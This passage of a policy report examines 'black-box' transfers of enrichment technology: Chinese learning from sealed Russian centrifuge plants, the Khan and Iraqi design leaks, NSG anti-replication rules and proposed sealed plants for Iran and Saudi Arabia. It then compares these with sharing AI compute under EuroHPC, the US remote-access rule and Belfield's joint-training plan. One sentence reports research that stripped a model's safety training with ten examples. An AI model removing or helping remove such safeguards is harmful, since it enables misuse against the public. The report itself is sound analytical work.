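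Only 1.5 million SWU of this capacity came from Russia. At the first Hanzhong plant's price of $300 per SWU of yearly capacity, the other 12.9 million would have cost China nearly $4 billion. Russia would never have won all those orders, but the sum gives an idea of how much a supplier can lose when its customer learns to make centrifuges.

Copying also reduces what inspectors can see. China offered the IAEA access to the first three Russian-supplied phases, but the agency, which was short of money, chose only the two at Hanzhong. Zhang also identified a small plant near Emeishan that he thinks CNNC built around 2006 as a pilot for its own centrifuges. The plant is separate from the public transport system and has its own road and entrance, and he judged that it most likely had military or mixed uses. China already had nuclear weapons, so this did not create a new nuclear power, but black-box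 transfer is meant to prevent such a plant in a country without them.

### Where the Chinese design came from

Zhang thinks the Chinese centrifuge is probably based on Russian technology. He describes no drawing, photograph or dismantled machine that would prove it, and China could have learned from the Russian plants in more than one way.

The simplest way for China to learn the technology would have been to open a centrifuge. It had hundreds of thousands on its territory, and an engineer could take one apart to measure the rotor, test the metal and study the bearings. This would not reveal how the factory made the parts or kept the machines so uniform. There is no public proof that anyone opened one. NuclearFuel reported that the Chinese operator saw no components even when machines were removed, which suggests that Russia took care to prevent this kind of inspection. But the report covers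 what happened under the contract, not what might have happened without Russia's knowledge.

Chinese engineers could also have learned a lot without opening a single casing. They trained on a working cascade and then ran full-scale plants for five years before CNNC produced its own centrifuge. Besides how to operate a plant, the most useful lesson may have been that short, simple machines work well in very large numbers, since China's own programme had been struggling with more difficult supercritical centrifuges. A supplier can't hide that lesson from the people who work in the plant every day.

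China's own research must account for part of the result. By 2002 the country had 44 years of centrifuge work, a specialised institute and long experience of handling uranium hexafluoride in diffusion plants. People who had failed to build a good centrifuge in the 1980s would still have understood a Russian one much better than beginners would. CNNC's public statements credit this research alone, but a company that wants to export enrichment has an obvious interest in presenting the design as its own.

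China may also have obtained centrifuge know-how from Urenco, through Pakistan. A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist who took Urenco designs to Pakistan, wrote that he briefed senior Chinese nuclear officials on European centrifuges in 1976, during a visit for Mao Zedong's funeral. He said that Chinese experts then came to Pakistan regularly to learn the technology, and that Pakistanis helped "put up a centrifuge plant" at Hanzhong, according to a Deccan Herald report based on a 2009 Washington Post story.

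Khan wrote this after Pakistan detained him in 2004 for selling nuclear technology, when he had good reason to make his dealings look like state policy. *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, by Albright and Brannan, found that his similar claims about Iran conflicted with what the IAEA had established. He also dismissed a newspaper report based on his own written statement as a "pack of lies". American officials did suspect nuclear cooperation between Pakistan and China at the time. But according to a 1983 State Department report cited in the National Security Archive's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009), it was Pakistan that asked China for help with enrichment.

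Even if Khan told the truth about Hanzhong, his help did not give China a good centrifuge. The pilot plant there disappointed the Chinese, who bought Russian machines instead. Zhang could not tell whether Khan had contributed much to the plant, and Lewis wondered whether Khan's help was one reason China started over.

According to Bukharin, Russian security officers in the Urals caught a Chinese national buying centrifuge documents and equipment from enrichment workers in 2000. It is not clear who sent the buyer or whether others got away. The attempt came two years before CNNC's first centrifuge and suggests that someone still wanted information that the plants in China did not provide.

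The timing is the best evidence that the Russian plants helped. China's programme ran for almost four decades without a commercially useful machine, then produced one within five years of the first Russian plant's opening. More money for nuclear power cannot fully explain this, because the government did not commit itself to rapid expansion until about 2004. The most likely explanation is that experienced Chinese engineers had a good example to learn from, and possibly some stolen or dismantled parts as well. If so, the black-box arrangement may have kept every casing shut and still not prevented China from becoming a competitor. It would also have given Russia about 13 years, from the opening of its first plant to the opening of the Chinese demonstration plant.

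### The leaks from Urenco's suppliers

The best-documented losses of centrifuge designs did not involve a customer's plant. In the early 1970s Khan worked for FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory that did contract work for UCN, Urenco's Dutch partner. UCN was in a hurry to set up a German centrifuge, the G-2, in the Netherlands. A veteran of the programme quoted by Nuclear Engineering International said this was why UCN gave Khan so much of the design data. In 1974, while working at UCN, Khan had access to classified documents for centrifuges of about 2 to 5 SWU a year. He left for Pakistan in 1975.

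A Dutch investigation that ended in 1980 concluded that Pakistan had obtained and copied a UCN design. Western intelligence agencies later found that Pakistan had also built two German models. They estimated its capacity at 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, which is tiny for a commercial plant but enough for a few weapons. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998.

Khan then sold centrifuge technology to other countries. Iran received centrifuge drawings through a middleman in about 1987, Libya received complete machines and ordered 10,000 more, and North Korea received designs and a small number of centrifuges. At the end of 2003, Pakistan confirmed that he had passed the know-how to all three.

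Iraq got its designs through a different contractor, MAN Technologie, a German company that worked with Urenco. In the 1980s, at least two of the company's experts gave Iraq blueprints for an early machine and a nearly complete set for the TC-11, then an advanced carbon-fibre model. IAEA inspectors found drawings in Iraq with the markings of Uranit, Urenco's German partner. Iraq planned to have a cascade of 500 machines running by 1996, but it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the inspectors ended the programme.

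In both cases the information came from people the technology holder's own side had allowed to see it. Covering the machines in France or New Mexico could not have stopped them. Sealing a customer's plant usefully limits how many more people learn the design, but the people who make the centrifuges still have to know it, including subcontractors' staff, whom the technology holder may not have chosen.

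Urenco investigated its security after the discovery in Iraq. According to people who knew the results, it found that none of its own employees were involved, and it sharply restricted what consultants and contractors could see. The Dutch had already tightened their controls in the late 1970s because of Khan, but Germany did not do the same until it had a leak of its own. In 2004 the Dutch government again called for adjustments, particularly to the need-to-know rule.

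### Whether a simple centrifuge needs stolen secrets

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues that a state may not need leaked know-how to build centrifuges. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he writes that nearly every state could make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He studied centrifuge programmes in twenty countries and drew on formerly secret American and British assessments. He says fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014).

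Part of his argument is that the technology has stagnated while ordinary industry has improved. Much of the basic design also didn't stay secret for long. Gernot Zippe developed it as a captive scientist in the Soviet Union. After leaving in 1956, he patented a version and spent two years working on it at the University of Virginia. Urenco's machines grew out of the same work. A Chinese centrifuge might therefore resemble a Russian one partly because both derive from Zippe's design.

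Kemp argues that simple centrifuges are enough for a weapons program. A plant that fuels one large reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for about 25 weapons a year, so a state that wants one weapon a year can manage with a small plant full of poor centrifuges. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a plant for as little as $20 million. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. If he is right, export controls and secrecy can't prevent proliferation by themselves, and governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons.

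The main reply is that having a design, or even the parts, is very different from having a working plant. Technicians learn much of the skill of handling, assembling and balancing the parts from experience, and may not think to write it down. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, Iran had all the materials it needed, but many of its centrifuges became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. The head of its atomic agency said they "turned to powder". The engineers took some time to work out that the technicians were the cause.

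Iran's timetable supports this reply. Iran bought drawings, some 2,000 components and a good deal of machinery in about 1987, but didn't begin assembling cascades at Natanz until about 2002. Libya achieved even less. It told the IAEA that it had failed to produce a working centrifuge despite a European expert's help, and inspectors in 2004 found much of its equipment still in boxes. This qualifies Kemp's count of fourteen countries, because a country that has made a centrifuge may still be years from running thousands of them together.

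Pakistan is harder for the sceptics to explain because it did build a working plant, but it had Khan himself as well as the drawings. The dispute predates Kemp's article, and LobeLog's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* describes it as one that has divided American nuclear experts since 1945.

People disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Urenco's early centrifuges provided 1 SWU a year or less, and by 2004 its best were approaching 100. A plant for one large reactor would need 140,000 of the early machines but only 1,400 of the later ones. A determined state might be able to build the early kind from public information, but nobody can sell enrichment at a competitive price with those. The secrets inside a modern centrifuge are therefore very valuable commercially. Keeping them secret offers less protection against a government that wants a few weapons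 and will accept an inefficient plant, although it prevents that government from building a much smaller and better one.

### What silence about Georges Besse II and Eunice can show

If someone had stolen centrifuge secrets from Georges Besse II or Eunice, the public might not know for a long time. Iran bought centrifuge drawings about 16 years before inspectors first saw the plant at Natanz, and the world learned the extent of Iraq's programme only because Iraq lost a war. Neither Georges Besse II nor Eunice ran before 2009, so even a theft in their early years could still be undiscovered. The authorities must report a suspected leak to the other governments, but the treaties don't require them to tell the public.

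The behaviour of the host countries is slightly better evidence. If American engineers had learned to make Urenco's centrifuges at Eunice, one might expect the United States to have a large plant of its own by now. Instead, Centrus runs a cascade of 16 American centrifuges in Ohio, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Another company, BWXT, is planning a pilot centrifuge plant in Tennessee as part of a contract to supply "unobligated" uranium, meaning uranium not bound by peaceful-use promises to other countries.

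However, the United States would have reason to develop its own machines even if Urenco's secrets had leaked, because under the 1992 agreement's promise of peaceful use it could not lawfully use a copied centrifuge to make material for weapons. France has even less reason to copy, since Orano owns half of ETC and has a treaty right to the machines it needs. China had no such right and no share in the company that made its centrifuges, so it had much more to gain from learning to build them.

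## Sealed enrichment plants on the soil of less trusted countries

France and the United States were low-risk hosts for a sealed enrichment plant. Both had possessed nuclear weapons for decades and were allies of the governments that controlled the design. If either had seized the machines, Urenco would have lost money and perhaps some secrets, but no new country would have gained the bomb. A country without nuclear weapons could use a sealed plant to enrich uranium for a bomb without opening the machines, because sealing them prevents copying but not misuse.

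No supplier has yet built a sealed centrifuge plant in a less trusted country, but governments have written rules for such a plant, and several proposals exist for Iran and Saudi Arabia.

### The rule against replication

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), now 48 governments that agree on common conditions for nuclear exports, tightened its enrichment rules in 2011. The new text appears in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011). The rules are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

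Under paragraph 6, a country that wants an enrichment plant must comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have no serious safeguards breach under consideration by the IAEA's board, follow the NSG's guidelines and run effective export controls. It must also promise peaceful use and permanent safeguards in an agreement with the supplier's government. Suppliers should authorise the transfer only if the country has an Additional Protocol in force or, until then, an approved substitute. The protocol lets inspectors visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops.

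Paragraph 7 makes the black box a general rule for any technology that had enriched uranium on a significant scale by the end of 2008, including the centrifuges then in commercial use. Suppliers should avoid transferring design and manufacturing technology "as far as practicable", and should seek the recipient's agreement to take the plant on terms that "do not permit or enable replication". They may share the information needed for regulation and for safe installation and operation. Partners may develop a newer technology together, but the same rule applies before they deploy a prototype. Members of a joint enrichment company may share designs among themselves, so the rule doesn't affect arrangements like ETC.

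Under the guidelines, suppliers should also guard against misuse by asking for a binding promise that the plant will never enrich above 20% and by designing it to make higher enrichment as difficult as practicable. Such a design is hard to achieve with centrifuges, because an operator can feed the enriched uranium back through them.

The NSG's members had argued about such rules for years. *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology* (McGoldrick, 2011), a study by a former American nuclear negotiator, describes a draft from November 2008 that members had still not adopted in May 2011. The obstacles it lists include disagreements inside the group, resistance from the Non-Aligned Movement (a bloc of mostly developing countries) and doubts about the group's legitimacy. Ruchkin's *International Uranium Enrichment Center in Angarsk* reports that few of the countries that might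 buy fuel under international schemes would give up a right to technology they might need later. These potential buyers also saw the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a fragile bargain and did not want further obligations on countries without nuclear weapons.

The final text shows signs of compromise. It states that paragraph 7 may not take away the rights of countries that meet the criteria. It also accepts a regional accounting system in place of the Additional Protocol, which suits Argentina and Brazil because they have such a system and have not adopted the protocol.

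The objectors had some reason to suspect a commercial motive, since Areva had suggested McGoldrick's study and helped pay for it. But their objection does not make the ban useless, because a customer that wants only fuel loses little if it cannot build centrifuges.

### Forden and Thomson's plant for Iran

Geoffrey Forden, a weapons expert at MIT, began working in 2005 on a plant that Iran could host but not take over, according to The Tech (2008), MIT's student newspaper. He and John Thomson, a retired British diplomat, proposed that a multinational company run a plant of 5 million SWU a year at Natanz, where Iran was building its own (Arms Control Wonk's *Forden and Thomson in JIR* (2006)). An article in The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, describes such a plant with Urenco machines. Non-Iranians would be the majority on every shift and hold the key management posts. The company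 would sell its fuel on the world market and divide the profits among its shareholders, and Iran would buy fuel like any other customer.

Iran was supposed to get a much better plant than it could build itself. According to The Forward, Iran's own early centrifuges could never have fuelled more than one reactor, while Urenco's could supply the 20 it planned by 2035. A plant of 5 million SWU could have supplied about 35 large reactors. It could also have made enough highly enriched uranium for about 900 weapons a year.

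American officials and other nuclear experts reacted coldly to the idea at first, when Iran had only 164 centrifuges. It came up again in the 2014 negotiations, but nobody built the plant. One objection by then, from a critic quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2014), was that Iran would set a bad example by winning international support for enrichment after defying the UN Security Council.

### The consortium proposed in 2025

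The United States revived part of the idea in its 2025 talks with Iran. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) reported that Iran could keep enriching at low levels while the two sides negotiated plants managed by a regional consortium. Iran would have to stop its own enrichment once it began to receive the benefits. Possible consortium members included Saudi Arabia, Oman, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and the United States, according to Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad.

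The negotiators disagreed about where the plant would stand. An Iranian official told Axios that Iran might accept a consortium if it operated on Iranian soil (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). On 4 June, Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei rejected the American proposal and said that halting enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question" (Sinaiee, *Island vibes?*, 2025). Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites later that month.

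By early November 2026, a second war was more than eight months old, and public diplomacy had moved to more basic matters. In June, President Trump suggested that he would accept a 15-year suspension of Iranian enrichment, but Iran wanted a shorter one (Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). In November, Qatar proposed that the United States lift its blockade and release frozen funds, and that Iran let inspectors into the bombed sites, before the two sides discussed the rest of the programme (Associated Press' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* (2026)). Iran had also sent its own proposal, but the official who told Reuters about it would not give details (Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026)). It could include a consortium, but nobody has said so publicly.

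### The plant that the United States might run in Saudi Arabia

The Saudi plan is closer to happening. The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, and on 24 August the administration sent it to Congress, which had 90 days of continuous session to block it. According to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), a 3 December analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, the agreement was expected to take effect later that month. Trump has said that approval depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel through the Abraham Accords, but the agreement does not contain that condition.

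The agreement does not itself authorise a plant. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), a critical analysis by an American group, explains that the governments must first complete a two-year joint study and then agree in writing. They would limit enrichment to 5% and could raise the limit to 20% after another study. The published text doesn't describe a black box, but according to press reports, the United States would build the plant and keep Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. Two side letters, which may contain the details, remain classified.

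If the study finds the plant unviable, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium on its own or with another supplier after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Davenport (2026), *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*. This gives American officials a reason to find the plant viable even if it is uneconomic, which it may well be. Saudi Arabia is taking bids for two reactors of 1,400 megawatts each, which together would need about 390,000 SWU a year. An international survey classed some of its uranium deposits as "severely uneconomic" to mine. A plant just large enough to supply the two reactors could still make enough material for about 70 weapons a year.

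It is also unclear whose centrifuges the plant would use. ETC's could be installed there only if four European governments all consented, and the American design has not yet run in a large commercial plant. The agreement allows the study to consider technologies that still need development.

The plan fits the NSG's rule on replication better than it fits the group's other conditions. Saudi Arabia has not adopted the Additional Protocol, so the United States would instead rely on a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA's board would have to approve. The guidelines allow substitutes only until a protocol is in force. American officials could argue that the agreement qualifies, but it does not require Saudi Arabia ever to adopt a protocol. According to the administration's own assessment, Saudi Arabia also lacks comprehensive export controls, which the guidelines list as a minimum criterion.

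### If the host seizes the plant

Foreign ownership is weak protection for a plant when the host's police control access to it. The Washington Examiner (2026) published a warning that Saudi Arabia could nationalise an American plant, as it did the oil company Aramco in 1980, and that a future US president might then have to consider military action. The Aramco takeover was a negotiated purchase spread over several years, so it is little evidence about the risk of a sudden seizure. However, a host might not need to seize a plant if it can buy out the owner.

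Forden and Thomson wanted to make a seized plant useless. They suggested that a component that is very hard to manufacture could destroy itself if someone stopped the rotor. A departing crew could then shut the plant down and leave machines that the host could not restart. The host also could not move working machines to a hidden site, because it would have to stop them first.

The disabling mechanism would have to work almost perfectly. If it disabled 99% of a 5-million-SWU plant, the remaining machines could enrich enough uranium for about nine weapons a year. It would also do nothing if the host took control before the crew could shut the plant down, because centrifuges can run for years without maintenance. Engineers could also study the parts of broken machines.

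A host country has its own reasons to refuse. An accident could trigger the mechanism that destroys the plant, and the supplier could threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute. Iran's main argument for enriching at home is that it can't rely on outsiders. A plant that foreigners can permanently disable would leave Iran nearly as dependent on them as a shareholder in the Angarsk enrichment center is.

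The crew matters more in Saudi Arabia than in Iran. Saudi Arabia has no enrichment plant, so an all-American crew would take most of the operating know-how with it when it left. Iran has run its own cascades for about two decades and could probably find people to operate a captured plant, even one with unfamiliar machines.

Germany proposed another remedy in 2006, an enrichment plant run by the IAEA on extraterritorial ground. Seizing the plant would do the host more political damage, because it would be taking property from an international agency rather than a rival government. But the host would still have the soldiers closest to the plant.

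### If the host makes weapons-grade uranium or builds a second plant

Secret misuse of the declared plant is the easiest of these dangers to guard against. The host would have to change the flow of gas in a hall full of foreign employees and hide the result from inspectors. In a regional consortium, some of those employees would come from neighbouring countries with a strong interest in reporting the misuse. The Saudi plant would have American operators, so the host would probably have to seize the plant before misusing it.

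The permitted level of enrichment determines how much warning other governments would get. Going from 20% to weapons grade takes little of the total work, so the second Saudi study could matter more than the first. Iran's national programme has accumulated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, by the IAEA's count, enough for about ten weapons at 25 kg of uranium-235 each. A consortium plant would not remove that stockpile, and on 11 November Iran repeated that it would not send its enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

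A hidden second plant is harder to prevent. Critics feared that Iran would use a multinational plant as cover for secret work. Thomson replied that foreign staff would make this more difficult and that sophisticated black-box machines would be hard to copy. His point about staff is convincing for Natanz but much less so for a workshop in another city, which the staff would have no reason to visit.

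The Saudi safeguards have the same gap. Inspectors could enter the sites covered by the agreement at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. But the Arms Control Association concludes from the text that they would probably have no right to visit undeclared sites. They would be well placed to catch misuse of the American plant but would have difficulty finding a copy built elsewhere, so much would depend on the black box preventing Saudi Arabia from learning how to build one.

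### If the host learns from the plant

Keeping the host's engineers out of the cascade hall blocks the most obvious way for the host to learn the technology, but the Arms Control Association identifies several others. Saudi officials could learn about the technology during the joint study, their nuclear regulator may ask for information about the plant, and Saudi Arabia must describe the plant to the IAEA. The NSG's rule permits disclosures to regulators, so a supplier can limit these disclosures but not avoid them.

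With a foreign-only crew, the host also loses much of what it wants. Saudi Arabia hopes to develop its own nuclear industry, and a plant where its citizens may not work contributes little to that. Forden and Thomson accepted some Iranian workers, presumably because Iran would have rejected anything less. Because Iran already had experience with its own centrifuges, those workers could have learned a good deal, as Chinese operators probably did from the sealed Russian plants.

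Iran would benefit from copying a modern centrifuge mainly because it could make a hidden plant much smaller. Saudi Arabia would be starting from nothing, so even a rough idea of a working design could save it some years.

### If the supplier leaves

A supplier may leave because of a war, sanctions or a change of government. It would then want to remove or at least disable the centrifuges, while the host would want to keep its source of fuel.

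Suppliers can reserve a right to take equipment back. American law lets the United States demand the return of what it has supplied if the partner tests a nuclear device made with material from the cooperation or violates its safeguards agreement. Neither condition would be met if the host nationalised the plant but left the inspectors in place. The NSG's guidelines also provide for the return of equipment if IAEA safeguards become impossible and the host rejects other forms of verification. To exercise any of these rights, the supplier would need the host's cooperation when the host has little reason to give it, since nobody can dismantle and ship thousands of centrifuges against the will of the government that controls the site.

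War would make an orderly departure even less likely. If a consortium had been operating at Natanz in June 2025, its foreign employees would have had to evacuate or keep working in a likely target. Inspectors lost access to the sites after they were bombed, and the Arms Control Association's *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* (2026) notes that it is still uncertain how much of Iran's programme survived. Saudi Arabia is across the Gulf from Iran, and its agreement with the United States runs for 30 years. The American crew of a Saudi plant would need a plan for shutting it down at short notice, and the published agreement does not contain one.

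## Sharing AI computing time without sharing methods

Unlike the supplier of an enrichment plant abroad, a supplier of AI computing time can keep its chips at home and end the arrangement by closing the partner's account. But by then the partner may have trained a model on those chips and downloaded its weights, which the supplier can't take back.

### How training compares with enrichment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment. Uranium ore becomes a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment turns that into material for reactors or weapons. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model, which may be below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders can potentially monitor them.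 Chips may even be easier to control at the source, because some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues point out that the comparison is inexact, because a chip does the processing and is not the material being processed. A chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material, and inspectors can't use many of the techniques they rely on for uranium. It is also easier to tell what someone might do with enriched uranium than with a capable model, which has many more uses.

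The most serious difference is that anyone with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can run the model without training it, while a country that obtains the design of a nuclear weapon still needs the material to build one. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it.

A centrifuge supplier's secrets are inside the machine, whereas in AI training the valuable methods are in the code and data that the user supplies. A partner that rents chips therefore learns nothing about anyone else's methods, but it may expose its own to the company that runs the data centre.

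### Three ways to share AI capacity

A technology holder can give a partner machine time, meaning the use of chips for the partner's own work. It can give the partner hosted access to a finished model, though the partner might then train its own model on the answers (distillation). Or it can let the model run in the partner's data centre and use confidential computing to try to hide the weights from the partner.

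Machine time protects the technology holder's weights and methods best, because the partner receives neither. It protects least against misuse, because the partner decides what to train. In this respect, it is more like lending the partner centrifuges than selling it enriched uranium, since a company that sells enriched uranium decides how far to enrich it.

Shared computing time would help many countries much more than cheap access to a model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that using someone else's model cheaply does not give a country the capacity to train one. He cites a 2024 survey of public cloud computing that found GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, in only 30 countries. China and the United States together had 49 of the cloud regions with GPUs, and all other countries combined had 52.

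A partner that starts from a model with public weights can misuse even a small amount of computing time. Gomes reports that Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. Limits on the amount of computing can stop a partner from training a leading model from scratch, but not from altering an existing one.

### How Europe divides up its machines

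The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU) buys supercomputers jointly with European governments and gives researchers and companies time on them. Some of these machines belong to its AI Factories, which also provide staff to help users. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three ways for companies to apply, and its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* gives the limits for medium-sized projects.

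| Access mode | Intended users | Computing time | How EuroHPC decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms and beginners | Small allocations for tests | First come, first served, within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most 3 months | First come, first served, within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large models or applications | More than 50,000 GPU hours over at most a year | Evaluation, with two deadlines a month |

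A GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. It is a cruder measure than an SWU, because a new chip does more work in an hour than an old one. But it gives users a definite quantity, which the shareholders at Angarsk never had. According to slides from the ADR Association (2025), these industrial users may receive up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of the machines' time, and small AI companies pay nothing for innovation projects. Companies from some associated countries outside the EU can also apply.

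The Fast Lane limit of 50,000 GPU hours is enough to run about 23 chips continuously for three months. That is useful for adapting a model but far less than a leading developer uses. Meta trained Llama 3, a large model from 2024, on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Those chips would reach the Fast Lane limit in just over three hours.

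Another EuroHPC scheme, for AI and data-intensive projects, awards computing time for a year after a technical review and a review by outside experts. It judges proposals on excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. None of these criteria covers what someone could do with the finished model. This is understandable for a programme meant to help European science and industry, but a supplier with less trusted partners would also need to assess the model's possible uses.

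The size of the planned AI gigafactories would make that question more pressing. The Council of the EU expects the next generation of leading models to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI Factory has. Under Council Regulation 2026/150, other members of EuroHPC must at least match the EU's additional funding for gigafactories. The Council says the EU may contribute by promising to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, which would be up to €510 million if the infrastructure cost €3 billion. The EU would then pass the time on to European start-ups, according to Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026).

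Eurodif's foreign owners also had a share of a plant's output, but the operator enriched the uranium for them, whereas a start-up with gigafactory time trains its own models.

Shared supercomputers usually give each project its own account and storage, and reserve processors for each job while it runs. This keeps users out of each other's files but protects them less from the operator, whose administrators can normally read what is on the machines. The European Parliament wants all gigafactories to meet common cybersecurity and data-protection standards, and the regulation excludes "high-risk vendors" from their supply chains. Such rules make a gigafactory harder to break into, but users still have to trust the operator.

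### The American rule on renting chips

In 2009 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that its export regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore still rent the same chip in another country.

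The Bureau of Industry and Security closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

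The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. In training, an H100 performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second. At that speed, 760 chips would need about two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, Belfield's figure for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

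A customer below the threshold could therefore still train a substantial model, given enough time. The threshold will also become less restrictive unless the bureau lowers it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. A customer might also rent from several data centres and stay below the limit at each. The rule partly addresses this by adding up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Combining unlinked sites for one training run is harder, but possible. In an experiment that Belfield cites, training a small model across separate sites was 1.7 to 2.3 times slower.

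The rule depends on knowing who the customer is, which can be difficult when several companies stand between the chip and its user. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, owned by a third company, YTL. Malaysia's government is now preparing advice for data-centre operators (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The new American rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

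One exemption covers commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, which do not need a licence. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is running, so it must either trust the customer's description or check it, and checking may expose the customer's code.

Gomes argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push users towards smugglers and unmonitored providers. This is a good reason to offer licensed machine time to customers who would accept supervision. It is a weaker reason to leave large-scale rental unregulated, because restrictions still set back a Chinese laboratory that moves to worse or more expensive chips.

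The same rule removed an export classification for model weights that came from a Biden-era regulation the government had never enforced. American export rules now limit the computing time that Chinese companies can rent, but have no separate category for weights.

### Belfield's plan for joint training

Partners could also train a model together and share the result. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading technology companies would pool money to buy the next generation of AI chips, build a large data centre and train a leading model. If this pilot went well, they would pay for a larger one. Eventually chip makers might sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or only to it, and the partnership could sell its older chips to its members.

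The allies would have some bargaining power because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have companies that the chip supply chain depends on, Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of electricity. But Belfield expects the US government to make the main decisions. It would notify and consult the other members, who could object or leave but would probably not have a vote. By contrast, the Treaty of Cardiff gave France a veto.

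The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The project could give members hosted access to the model. It could instead send the weights to a licensed company or public body in each country, which could adapt the model and offer it to local users. Belfield compares this with a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. Someone would have to check that the licensed bodies did not copy the weights or train dangerous abilities into the model. That is harder than monitoring fuel, because an inventory check can reveal that a fuel assembly is missing but not that a file has been copied.

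His main model for the partnership is the American F-35 fighter programme, which divides its foreign partners into three tiers that reflect how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. The rule at ETC is almost the opposite, because owning shares does not give access to secrets. If contributing to an AI project gave access to technology as it does in the F-35 programme, the largest contributors would gradually learn the methods, and the project would be a black box only for the smaller ones.

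In arguing for sharing costs, Belfield also assumes that better models will keep requiring much more computing power. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

### Who would see the code, data and results

Suppose that partners supply the money, electricity and chips while one laboratory does the training. Most of them could do their part without seeing the methods:

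| Contributor | What it needs to know | What the laboratory could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | Costs, schedule, computing time used, test results | Code, data recipe, weights |
| Electricity supplier | Expected load and how suddenly it may change | Everything about the model |
| Chip maker | Hardware faults and which calculations run slowly | Data recipe, weights, most of the code |
| Data-centre operator | Number of chips, length of jobs, network and cooling needs | Code, data and weights, if the machines can hide them from administrators |

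The chip maker is the hardest party to exclude completely. If a training program runs slowly, the chip maker's engineers may need to see the part of the code that causes the problem. Their access would be a "gray" area in the black box, like that of safety regulators and assembly workers at a centrifuge plant.

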